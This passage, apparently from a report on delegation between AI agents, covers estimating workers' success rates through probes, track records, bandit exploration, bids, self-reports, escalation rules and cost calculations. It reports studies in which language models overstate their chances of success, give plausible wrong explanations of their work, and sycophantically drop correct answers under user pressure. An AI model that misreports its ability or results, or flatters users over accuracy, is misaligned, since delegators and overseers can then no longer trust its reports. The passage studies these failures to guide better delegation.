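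A new worker has to attempt all the probes once, but nothing needs retraining. When Wu and Lu replaced all six workers with four that their system had never used, the system averaged 50.2 points over eight benchmarks. Conductor, an earlier orchestrator that had learned during training which models to assign, scored 40.9, almost the same as the best new worker alone (40.8). Part of the advantage comes from how Wu and Lu's system splits up tasks and combines answers, since running all four workers and merging their answers scored 47.5.

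When Wu and Lu tested the choice of worker separately, the gains were much smaller. On tasks from the same sources as the probes, the workers the system chose succeeded 70.2% of the time, against 68.3% for always using the strongest worker. If the system had known in advance which workers would succeed on each task, it would have reached 82.7%, though some of those successes were probably luck that no estimate could have predicted.

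The advantage almost disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. Wu and Lu removed one source of probes at a time and tested the system on tasks from that source. It succeeded on 75.5% of them, compared with 75.3% for the strongest worker. If no probe resembles the ledger job, a delegator may do just as well to ignore the estimates and either give the job to its strongest worker or keep it.

Tasks with similar wording can also differ in difficulty. An exercise with ten entries in each ledger may read almost the same as a real discrepancy among thousands of entries. The system does calculate how closely the probes resemble the new work. A delegator could use a figure like this to decide how far to trust the estimate, trusting it less when even the most similar probes differ greatly from the new work.

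### The arithmetic of a track record

A record of past delegations has a clear advantage over any probe, because it comes from the delegator's own tasks, briefs and tools. The simplest way to turn it into an estimate comes from the Beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002 for rating people in online trade. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tasks, the estimate is

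(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no record, the formula gives 50%. One success raises the estimate to 67%, and nine successes in 11 tasks give 77%, a little below the raw rate of 82%. This keeps a delegator from concluding after one success that a worker never fails. But for a worker that has never attempted a job like the ledgers, the starting estimate of 50% is twice the true figure. A delegator that knows such jobs usually fail could start lower, for example by adding one imaginary success and three imaginary failures to the record, which gives 25% before the first attempt.

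Short records leave much uncertainty about a delegatee's skills. In DecisionBench, the top strength in Claude Opus 4.7's measured profile is following a company's policies, based on nine successes in 11 tasks. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 52% to 95%. The profile also labels one skill a strength at 79% (41 of 52) and another a weakness at 78% (57 of 73). The interval for the weakness alone runs from about 67% to 86%, so the data can't show that the model is better at one skill than the other.

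Proving high reliability takes much longer. A worker with a 95% success rate has about a 5% chance of completing 59 jobs in a row. A delegator that wants 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95% therefore needs about 59 consecutive successes. These have to be different jobs, because Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that repeated attempts at the same job tend to have the same result.

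### When a record doesn't apply

A long record can mislead if the tasks were easy. Suppose the orchestrator wants to know whether its worker matches its own 87% chance of success on the ledgers or has only the 25% chance used so far. On the item response curves from the previous section, the weaker kind of worker completes 98% of renamings and the stronger kind 99.9%. The stronger kind is therefore only about one and a half times as likely to complete twenty renamings without an error, but about 42 times as likely to succeed at three different jobs like the ledgers. Adding all the results together would hide this difference, because 200 perfect renamings produce an estimate of 99.5% that is almost no help in predicting performance on the ledgers.

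Delegators tend to create track records themselves. A cautious delegator assigns only easy jobs, so the successes it records don't show how the delegatee would do on the jobs the delegator kept. The record may also count unnoticed failures as successes. If the worker gives a plausible but wrong explanation for the ledgers and the orchestrator accepts it, the record gains a success on the kind of job where errors are hardest to see.

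Old results become misleading when a developer updates the model behind a worker. Suppose a worker completed all 200 of its jobs, but its new version fails every second one. After ten more jobs, the Beta formula still gives an estimated success rate of 97%. Jøsang and Ismail proposed a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of every earlier result each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate drops to about 65% after those ten jobs.

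With forgetting, the weights of even an endless record add up to only ten tasks, so a perfect worker could never score above 11/12, or 92%. That is too low for jobs that require near-certainty. Forgetting is also gradual, whereas a model update happens all at once. If the delegator knows which version it is using, it can start a new record at each update and treat the old one as a rough first guess. Gao and colleagues restricted their profiles to the models available on 29 April 2026 for a similar reason. Even a good upgrade can invalidate part of a record, since the new version may fail at something the old one could do.

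A delegator with little experience of a worker can ask other agents about their experience with it. TRAVOS, a trust model that Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, also begins with the Beta formula and the delegator's own results. If these leave too much uncertainty, it collects other agents' reports and gives less weight to agents whose earlier reports were inaccurate. This guards against liars, but even an honest report may not apply to the new delegator, because another orchestrator may have written better briefs or given the worker better tools.

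Shared registries would make such records easier to find. Tomašev and colleagues describe registries that list each agent's skills, past activity, completion rate and availability, but expect them not to scale to very large networks. They also want delegators to check an agent's current state as well as its reputation, including how full its context window is. A worker with an excellent record may still fail at the ledgers if earlier work has left no room for them in its context window.

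### Workers that never get a chance

A delegator learns about a worker only by giving it work. It can correct an overestimate by noticing failures in the jobs it assigns, but if it underestimates the worker, it will stop assigning jobs and may never discover the mistake. For example, a worker that succeeds 90% of the time has a 10% chance of failing its first job. The Beta formula would then estimate its success rate at 33%, and a delegator that always chose the worker with the highest estimate could use a mediocre rival from then on.

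Choosing a less familiar worker in order to learn about it is called exploration. A standard method, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each worker's success rate that shrinks as its record grows:

score = success rate + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of jobs the delegator has assigned so far, *n* is how many of them went to this worker, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that after 20 jobs, worker A has succeeded at 14 of 18 and worker B at one of two. A's score is 0.78 + 0.58, or 1.36, and B's is 0.50 + 1.73, or 2.23. The next job goes to B despite its lower success rate, because two jobs are too few to judge it by.

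Language models don't seem to explore this way on their own. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had models repeatedly assign arithmetic questions to one of two workers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The delegating model wasn't given these rates, but before each choice it received a record of how often it had used each worker and how well that worker had done. In 30 runs of 50 questions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one worker within the first few rounds, in many runs the less accurate one, and keep it to the end.

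Choosing the wrong worker in this test made little difference, about five correct answers in 50. Even a careful delegator couldn't have been sure which worker was better, because it takes nearly 400 questions per worker to detect a ten-point difference reliably. The error was to stop collecting evidence while there was still so little of it.

Choi and colleagues saw the same habit in groups of models that consulted each other. On difficult science questions, GPT-5 could consult Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, and it chose Qwen 294 times out of 297. Qwen may have been the best of the three, but GPT-5 chose the other two only three times in total, far too few to establish that.

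In this group test, the prompt explicitly told the models to balance exploring with using what they already knew, but the instruction didn't work well. In another test, ten copies of Qwen each held different passages of text, and the copy with the useful passage changed from question to question. Models given the instruction chose worse than random selection because they kept consulting the same copy.

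Choi and colleagues' method, MACE, made better choices than the models that followed the instruction, using the same information. It estimates how useful each peer will be and adds a calculated bonus for uncertainty, much like the formula above. The uncertainty depends on the situation, so a peer that has answered many questions can still count as unfamiliar on a new kind of question. Choi and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that MACE's total loss from poor choices grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. They also constructed a case in which the loss from always choosing the best performer so far grows in proportion to the number of rounds. MACE needs feedback after each round on whether the answer was right, which an orchestrator often can't get for a job like the ledgers.

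Exploration also means giving real work to workers that may fail at it. A delegator can limit the damage by exploring on jobs it can check and undo, such as a query on a copy of the database. It can also turn finished work into probe tasks. Once the orchestrator has traced the ledger discrepancy itself, it can have the worker attempt the same job from the original files and check the result against its own answer. A failure would harm nothing, and the result would be evidence about the kind of job on which the orchestrator is most likely to misjudge the worker.

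## Asking the delegatee: bids, refusals and calls for help

Asking the worker whether it can trace the ledger discrepancy may be the easiest way to find out. The worker might have information the orchestrator lacks, such as which files it can open, and asking one question takes far less effort than running a set of probe tasks. But the answer helps only if the worker can judge its own ability and reports that judgement honestly.

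### Bidding for a task

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out a formal way of asking delegatees to bid for work. In a network of computers, or nodes, any node with a job to hand out can become that job's manager, and any idle node can offer to be the contractor.

The manager first broadcasts an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must include, and a deadline. Nodes that meet the conditions rank the task against others they have heard about and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager then ranks the bids and awards the contract, either at the deadline or as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. The winner may split up the task and become the manager of its parts.

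Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. A manager without sensors announces that it needs signal data from nodes in its area, and asks bidders for their position and the name and type of each sensor. One node lists its position and three sensors in its bid, and the manager awards it a contract to use two of them. The manager chooses nodes that give it a good spread of sensors, while a sensor node chooses the nearest manager.

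These bids consist of facts about hardware, which a node can report without judging its own skill. A bidder can also list what it lacks, such as a procedure that the manager could send. An orchestrator could use the same format for the ledger job by requiring read access to both ledgers, and a worker could ask for the import logs in its bid. But the orchestrator also needs to know whether the worker would find the cause of the discrepancy, which the worker could only predict.

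Bidders may also have a reason to exaggerate. A self-interested agent can gain by bidding on many jobs and completing only the most profitable. In 1995, Sandholm and Lesser extended the protocol so that contractors that back out pay a penalty agreed in advance. The penalty deters bidders that expect to fail, but not those that wrongly expect to succeed.

### Confidence before the work starts

Language models usually expect to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failure would be a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident,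 but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used longer jobs, 100 software tasks that required changing 107 lines across four files on average. For each task, a second copy of the model doing the work explored the code without running it and estimated the chance of success. Another copy estimated that chance after reading the finished work.

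| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Before attempting the tasks, Gemini gave almost every one a 99% chance of success, so its estimates would not help a delegator choose which tasks to assign. The paper emphasises Gemini's estimate of 77%, against an actual success rate of 22%, but Gemini made that estimate after the work.

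All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better when made before the work than after it. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be chance, but one case suggests how they might arise. Before an attempt to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the job depended on knowing the exact name of an internal option. The copy of the model that reviewed the patch raised the estimate to 82% because the patch looked plausible, but it failed.

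Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate cut the average overestimate to 26 percentage points for GPT, 40 for Gemini and 20 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, so a delegator could have made the same correction by subtracting a constant. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failures than on successes, which is more useful, but that difference could be due to chance.

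### Contracts with a price for failure

An overconfident delegatee could still turn down work sensibly if it were cautious enough. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. It could see its earlier contracts and results, and was instructed to learn from its failures.

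At these stakes, a contract is worth 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, where *p* is the chance of success. A worker with a 25% chance loses 50 cents on average by accepting. If it believes its chance is 70%, it expects to gain 40 cents, so accepting is rational given that belief.

The models behaved roughly this way. Nearly all their decisions were consistent with a threshold on the probabilities they stated, and they were cautious about risk. Their losses therefore came mainly from misjudging their chances rather than from recklessness.

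The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.5 and other Claude Sonnet models also became much more profitable.

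Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, dropping the contracts it was least sure of, but it didn't get better at telling which ones it could complete. Its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, so an orchestrator would have learned more from which contracts it accepted than from the percentages it gave. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures.

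These results have two qualifications. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. They also drew the contracts from tasks that either all the original models had solved or all had failed, so a model could choose well by knowing what is hard for language models in general, without knowing anything specific about itself.

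### What a model knows about itself

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for that more specific knowledge by asking 20 models whether they could answer questions on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and then testing them. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which were hard, but differed in how readily they said they could answer.

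The researchers then compared the models in pairs. If the models' self-assessments are accurate, a model that predicts it can answer a question should do better on it than one that predicts it can't. The correlation between these predictions and relative performance was close to zero (0.04 on factual questions), and it disappeared between models of similar overall accuracy.

Mathematics seemed to be an exception, until Moran and Whiting found that models trained to reason often solved a problem when asked only whether they could solve it. A psychologist wouldn't call that self-knowledge, but the answer is still useful evidence for a delegator. For a two-hour job, though, getting that answer would take about as much work as the job itself.

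Other models' assessments were often more informative than a model's own. For each kind of question, Moran and Whiting asked a representative model 20 times whether it could answer, then compared its answers with the average assessment from all the models. The average predicted the model's results better in six of seven comparisons. On one mathematics test, GPT-4o's self-assessment had an AUC of 0.63, against 0.74 for the average.

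They deliberately picked models of middling ability and confidence for this test, so the consensus might suit a much weaker worker less well. A consensus can also be wrong. On 87% of the tasks, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed beforehand on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The way a model explains its confidence can also predict its success better than its answer does. Moran and Whiting trained a simple program to make this prediction from features of the explanation, such as its length and its use of words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". The program beat the model's own answers on three of the six tests. On legal questions its AUC was 0.79, while the model's own answers did slightly worse than chance.

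An outside reader may also make better use of a model's record than the model does. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) asked models to predict how their behaviour would vary between situations, such as how often they would abandon a right answer when a user objected. When the models were given their own past results, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of their behaviour from the same records had a correlation of 0.28.

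Only one of the nine evaluations concerned ability, measured as accuracy in different academic subjects. The models' predictions from their own records had a correlation of 0.10, and Claude Sonnet 4's had a correlation of 0.19. The average of other models' scores had a correlation of 0.83, because subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for all of them. An orchestrator could therefore learn a good deal from how similar models have done. Models' results can differ more on single tasks than on whole subjects, as METR's comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed.

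Models also predicted higher scores for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general", and their predictions about themselves were not clearly more accurate. An orchestrator might therefore do better to ask a worker how a typical AI agent would do on the job. The newer and larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did not predict their own scores detectably better than the smaller models in the study did.

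### Why a delegatee accepts a job it should refuse

A delegatee may accept a task despite having doubts. In medicine, juniors often keep such doubts to themselves. *Risk*, an article from the medical defence organisation MDDUS, cites 2004 work by Cosby and colleagues on the authority gradient and quotes a staff member who regards a questionable decision as "the doctor's call".

For *Communication Failures* (2004), Sutcliffe, Lewton and Rosenthal interviewed 26 residents, doctors still in training, at a large American teaching hospital about some 70 recent mishaps, most of which involved failed communication. The researchers traced these failures partly to the social structure of medicine, and residents described hesitating.

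Inexperience, as well as fear of a senior colleague, can keep a delegatee silent. AHRQ, the US government agency for healthcare research, published the case of a medical student who saw a team skip sterile preparation before a procedure. He was new to the setting and assumed that practice was different for children, so he told nobody. A weak delegatee often can't tell whether a job is wrong or only looks wrong because they lack experience.

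Silence can also mislead colleagues who have the same doubt. In *Speaking up*, Srivastava (2013) recounts how two physicians each doubted whether a patient was fit for surgery but said nothing, and learned that they had shared the doubt only after he died. An orchestrator that treats silence as confidence could make a similar mistake, although these cases concern other people's decisions and none shows a junior accepting a job beyond their own ability.

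Language models have no career to protect, but their training can have a similar effect. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a refusal. Attempting the task is then worth *p* points on average, so it beats refusing whenever there is any chance of success. Moran and Whiting suggest that this kind of reward encourages overconfidence. If a wrong answer instead cost *c* points, attempting would pay only when

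*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Moran and Whiting cite newer training methods that reward calibrated confidence, but it is still unknown whether these produce real self-knowledge.

Models also tend towards *sycophancy*, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. They may not predict this about themselves. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, but it sometimes did. If an orchestrator describes the ledger job as straightforward, sycophancy might lead a delegatee to accept it, although the evaluation tested answers to questions, not offers of work.

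Half of Barkan and colleagues' contracts were beyond the model's ability, so they also show how models respond to infeasible work. Refusing was unusually easy because declining was an explicit option that cost nothing, and the prompt included a warning that some contracts were very challenging. Even so, GPT-4.1 didn't learn to decline enough contracts to make a profit. A typical brief doesn't give the worker an option to decline, so models may refuse even less often in practice.

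Delegators can make refusal easier. In the American Medical Association article *To err is human. To speak up?*, a physician named Martinez says that when he starts work with a new team, he tells them that he expects them to speak up and that anyone can make a mistake. An orchestrator could similarly write in its brief that returning the ledger job unsolved is acceptable and that a wrong explanation is worse than none. This may encourage a worker to report its doubts, but it won't help if the worker has none.

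### When to stop and ask

After starting a job, a worker may find difficulties it couldn't foresee. It can then *escalate* by handing the job, or a question about it, back to a more capable agent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent must repeatedly decide whether to continue or stop.

At each step, the worker has a belief *b*, the probability that its finished answer would be right. If it escalates, it pays a cost γ, and the stronger agent succeeds with probability *q*. If it finishes the job itself, it pays *R* for the remaining work. A wrong answer costs *L* in either case. Escalating is cheaper than finishing when

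γ + (1 − *q*)*L* < *R* + (1 − *b*)*L*

which means that the worker should escalate when

*b* < *q* − γ/*L* + *R*/*L*

Suppose a wrong explanation of the ledgers would cost the company $100, escalation costs $20, the rest of the worker's attempt costs $5, and the orchestrator has an 87% chance of success. The worker should continue only if its own chance of success is above 0.87 − 0.20 + 0.05, or 72%. A worker that correctly puts its chance at 25% should escalate, at an expected cost of $33. If the same worker believes its chance is 80%, it continues, at an expected cost of $80, which is $47 more than escalating.

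If the worker had put its chance at 60%, it would still have been wrong by 35 points, but it would have escalated and lost nothing. An error does harm only if it moves the belief across the threshold. Shaikh proves that the average loss under this rule is at most *L* times the average gap between the worker's belief and the probability that the evidence supports. Calibration therefore matters a great deal, because a better threshold can't help a worker that is sure of a wrong answer.

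The simple rule compares stopping now with finishing the job, and leaves out the option of working a little longer and then deciding. Shaikh's full rule includes that option by starting at the last step and working backwards to calculate what each earlier decision is worth. If more work adds little cost and is informative, it is often better to keep working before deciding. In a simulation, the simple rule escalated 62% of questions at the first step and reached 93.4% accuracy overall. The full rule escalated only 40% in total and reached 96.0% accuracy at a lower cost.

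In another simulation, Shaikh made some failures look like successes. When 30% of failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The worker also escalated 37% of the time instead of 47%, although it needed help just as much.

A small test used two Qwen2.5-Coder models on 257 short programming tasks. Alone, the smaller model solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. While the smaller model wrote, a program estimated its chance of success from the probabilities the model had assigned to each word and its alternatives. When the estimate fell below a fixed threshold, the larger model took over.

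Accuracy rose to 74.7%, and the two models together generated slightly fewer words than the small one had alone, because the system abandoned failing attempts early. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to escalate gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more words than the small model alone. These totals count words from both models equally, so they understate the computation that escalating requires. The test also used a fixed threshold and one pair of models, and it didn't try the full stopping rule.

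The large model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the small one had failed. A worker that used the large model's overall success rate as *q* would overestimate the benefit of escalation, because the jobs that are hardest for the worker are often hard for the orchestrator too.

This method relies on word probabilities, which many commercial models don't reveal. Asking for an estimate of the chance of success partway through is easier but has produced contradictory results. On tasks of up to 70 steps, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of Claude Opus 4.5 read the unfinished work, and its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The estimate fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. An orchestrator that took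 the job back whenever the estimate dropped below 50% would have interrupted many attempts that were going well.

### A weaker model with a stronger adviser

A worker can also ask for advice without handing over the task. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a product released in April that reverses the usual arrangement, in which a strong model directs weaker ones. The weaker model, Sonnet or Haiku, runs the whole task and consults Opus when it faces a decision it can't reasonably make. Opus reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens, and the weaker model continues. Developers can limit the number of consultations.

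Asking an adviser for help takes less foresight than bidding, because the worker only has to notice a difficulty when it reaches one. The adviser sees the context, so it can also correct mistakes the worker hasn't mentioned. The expensive model writes very little.

In Anthropic's own tests, Haiku 4.5 answered 41.2% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, when Opus 4.6 advised it, compared with 19.7% on its own. The combination still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task. With the adviser, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a programming benchmark and cost 11.9% less per task.

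Haiku's gain is too large to be chance on 1,266 questions. Sonnet's is harder to interpret, because Anthropic changed other settings when it added the adviser. Sonnet used extended thinking when it worked alone, but with the adviser it had thinking turned off and a special coding prompt. Those changes could explain some of the saving, and perhaps some of the gain.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the weaker models asked for advice, or whether they asked on the tasks they would otherwise have failed. The worker still decides when to ask, so overconfidence remains a risk. On the ledger job, it might find a late invoice that explains half the difference, consider the job done and never consult Opus. A delegator could reduce that risk by requiring a consultation at fixed points, such as before the worker commits to an explanation, though some of those calls would be unnecessary.

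### How far a self-report should move the estimate

The right adjustment depends on how differently the worker answers when it is going to succeed and when it is going to fail. Bayes' rule gives the size:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if it will succeed ÷ chance of this answer if it will fail)

When a worker accepts almost every job, its rare refusals deserve far more weight than its acceptances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker says "I can do this" to 95% of the jobs it will complete and 80% of those it will fail. The orchestrator starts from a 25% chance of success on the ledgers, or odds of 1 to 3. A yes multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, which raises the chance to only 28%, while a no multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, which lowers it to 8%.

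The AUC gives a rough guide to the percentages. The table below assumes that the worker's estimates follow two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures. A high report is one standard deviation above the midpoint between the two averages, and a low report is one below. The orchestrator again starts at 25%.

| AUC of the worker's reports | Chance after a low report | Chance after a high report |
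|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 22% | 28% |
| 0.62 | 18% | 34% |
| 0.76 | 11% | 48% |
| 0.85 | 7% | 59% |

In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, models' estimates of their own success before starting work had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.64, so even a confident report should raise the delegator's estimate by less than about ten points. The word-probability signal in Shaikh's test reached an AUC of 0.76, but only at the end of an attempt. Whether a report counts as high also depends on what that worker usually says. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so an estimate of 90% from it would be low.

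An orchestrator therefore needs a record that pairs the worker's past reports with the results to correct the general level of the estimates. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's estimates of finished work and removed almost all their average calibration error. But the original estimates barely separated successes from failures, so most of the corrected estimates must have been close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%, like the flat orchestrator's.

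Even these adjustments are too large if the report repeats what the orchestrator already knows. If an orchestrator has set its estimate at 25% because jobs like the ledgers are hard for most models, it shouldn't lower the estimate again because the worker says such jobs are hard. When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behavior, models' direct reports about themselves added no detectable information.

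A specific, checkable statement deserves much more weight. If the worker says it can't open the second ledger, the orchestrator can test the permission itself, and should put the chance of success near zero until it fixes the problem. Once the worker has access, the estimate returns to 25%, because it was that low for other reasons.

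## Deciding whether to delegate, to whom and in what pieces

To decide whether to delegate, the orchestrator has to consider the worker's estimated chance of success and compare the resources needed to delegate the job with those needed to do it alone.

### A cost rule

Take the ledger job, with invented costs in arbitrary units. The orchestrator spends 10 units if it does the work itself, and it has an 89% chance of success. In the other 11% of cases it gets the answer wrong without noticing, and the company loses 50 units by acting on it. The average cost of keeping the job is therefore

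10 + 0.11 × 50 = 15.5

The worker costs only 1 unit, and checking its answer costs another 1. If the answer is wrong, the check catches the mistake 60% of the time, and the orchestrator redoes the job for 15.5. The other 40% of failures get through and cost 50 each. A failure by the worker thus costs 0.6 × 15.5 + 0.4 × 50, or 29.3 on average. If *p* is the worker's chance of success, the average cost of delegating is

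2 + 29.3 × (1 − *p*)

This is less than 15.5 when *p* is above about 0.54.

An orchestrator that assumes the worker has the same 89% chance of success as itself expects delegating to cost 5.2 units, a third of the cost of keeping the job. The worker's true chance is 25%, which raises the expected cost of delegating to 24 units. Delegating therefore costs 8.5 units more than keeping the job, although the orchestrator expected to save about 10. It would have made the same assignment, with the same loss, if it had estimated the worker's chance at 60%.

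The quality of the check matters as much as that of the worker. If the check caught every failure, delegating to a worker with a 25% success rate would cost 2 + 0.75 × 15.5, or 13.6, and would still be worthwhile. To break even at that success rate, the check has to catch about 93% of failures. The ledger job has no such check. With no check at all, delegating costs 1 + 50 × (1 − *p*) and is worthwhile only if *p* is above 71%.

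### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the check never rejects a right answer. If it wrongly rejected one right answer in ten, delegating to a worker with a 90% chance of success would take another 1.4 units. The rule also assumes that every failure is equally likely to be caught, although a plausible wrong explanation of the ledgers is more likely to pass the check than an absurd one.

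It also assumes that a job the worker has failed is no harder than average for the orchestrator. In Shaikh's programming test, the larger model solved only 56% of the tasks the smaller one had failed. If the orchestrator's chance of success on failed jobs also dropped to 56%, redoing one would take 32 units instead of 15.5. The worker would then need about a 66% chance of success to be worth using.

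The example leaves out the time spent writing the brief and waiting for the answer. Tomašev and colleagues use *delegation overhead* for the total resources spent on negotiating, drawing up a contract, checking the result and reasoning about all of this. This overhead creates what they call a complexity floor, below which a delegator should do the task itself. In the example, the worker and the check cost 2 units, so the orchestrator should keep any job it can reliably do for less. Renaming three fields probably falls below the floor, while renaming 5,000 doesn't.

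The rule also shows how much better information is worth. Suppose the orchestrator thinks the worker's chance on the ledgers is equally likely to be 25% or 89%. The average is 57%, so delegating has an average cost of 14.6, slightly less than keeping the job. If the orchestrator first found out which figure was right, it would keep the job at 25% and delegate it at 89%, for an average cost of 10.4. Finding out is therefore worth up to about 4 units. A few probe tasks would be worth somewhat less, because they would leave some doubt.

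### Why the best-looking worker disappoints

Now suppose the orchestrator can choose among five workers, each with a true success rate of 60% on some kind of job, and it tests each one on ten such jobs. The tests are unbiased, but some workers will score above 60% by luck, and the highest of the five scores will be about 77% on average. An orchestrator that picks the top scorer and trusts its score will overestimate that worker's success rate by about 17 percentage points on average.

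When analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, so the option disappoints on average. This happens even if no estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*.

More candidates make the error larger, and more testing makes it smaller. With 20 equally good workers and ten tests each, the best score averages about 87%. With five workers and 100 tests each, it averages about 66%. The error also shrinks, on average, as the candidates' true abilities move further apart, because a worker who is far better than the rest will usually come first on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulation results, but this pattern held.

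As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In a simple version, the delegator moves each score toward the group's average:

adjusted score = average + *B* × (score − average)

*B* = spread² / (spread² + noise²)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the workers' true success rates, and the noise is the standard deviation that chance adds to a test score. For ten tests at a success rate of about 60%, the noise is 15.5 points. If the spread is 10 points, *B* is 0.29, and a score of 80% shrinks to 66%. After 100 tests the noise is 4.9 points, *B* is 0.81, and the same score shrinks to 76%. If the workers are all equally good, *B* is zero and every score shrinks to 60%.

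A delegator seldom knows the spread in advance but can estimate it from all the workers' scores together, which statisticians call a hierarchical analysis. According to a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler's paper used this approach, as did an overlapping paper that the post's author co-wrote a year later.

If every worker has taken the same number of tests, shrinking the scores keeps the workers in the same order and affects only whether the best one is judged good enough. If some workers have taken more tests than others, it can also change who comes first. A worker with nine successes in ten tests has a higher raw score than one with 85 in 100, but their adjusted scores are 69% and 80%. The exploration bonus described earlier would favour the less tested worker instead, so the adjusted score is the better guide when a failure would be serious.

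The curse can also affect a delegator with only one worker, because the delegator still chooses which jobs to delegate. Suppose the worker has a 50% chance of succeeding at every job, and the delegator's estimates are 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half, so they are right on average. With a threshold of 54%, it delegates only the jobs it overestimated. It rated those at 70%, but half of them fail.

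### Splitting the job

If the worker can't be trusted with the whole ledger job, the orchestrator might give it the job in smaller pieces. In the half-life model, splitting the job doesn't by itself improve the chance of getting it all right. The worker has a 25% chance of getting two hours of work right and a 71% chance for half an hour, but all four half-hour pieces must be right, and the chance of that is still 25%.

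Splitting helps because the orchestrator can check each piece and have only the failed ones redone. If the check catches every failure and each failed piece gets one independent retry, the chance of getting a half-hour piece right rises from 71% to 91%. The chance of getting all four right is then about 70%.

| Arrangement | Chance that the whole job is right |
|---|---|
| Whole job, no check | 25% |
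| Four pieces, no checks | 25% |
| Whole job, reliable check, one retry | 44% |
| Four pieces, checks that catch 60% of failures, one retry each | 48% |
| Four pieces, reliable checks, one retry each | 70% |
| Eight pieces, reliable checks, one retry each | 81% |
| Four pieces, reliable checks, orchestrator redoes failed pieces | 97% |

The table assumes that retries are independent of first attempts, which is optimistic. In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task mostly ended the same way. If a retry succeeded only half as often as a first attempt, the 70% would fall to 43%. It may therefore be better for the orchestrator to redo the failed pieces, as in the last row, which on average would mean doing a little more than one piece in four. That row's 97% is also optimistic, because it assumes that pieces the worker failed are no harder than usual for the orchestrator.

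The table also leaves out the work of combining the results, which may be the hardest part for current models. In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded how well ten orchestrators split up jobs, assigned the parts and combined the results, and they scored lowest on combining.

Some jobs also split better than others. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. The system did best on broad questions with independent parts, such as naming every board member of the technology companies in the S&P 500. Anthropic considered such systems a poor fit for work where agents must share the same context or depend heavily on each other. The ledger job is partly like that, because it may take both ledgers to explain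 an entry missing from one.

Some of that improvement may have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it well. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, while single agents used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

### Pieces that someone can check

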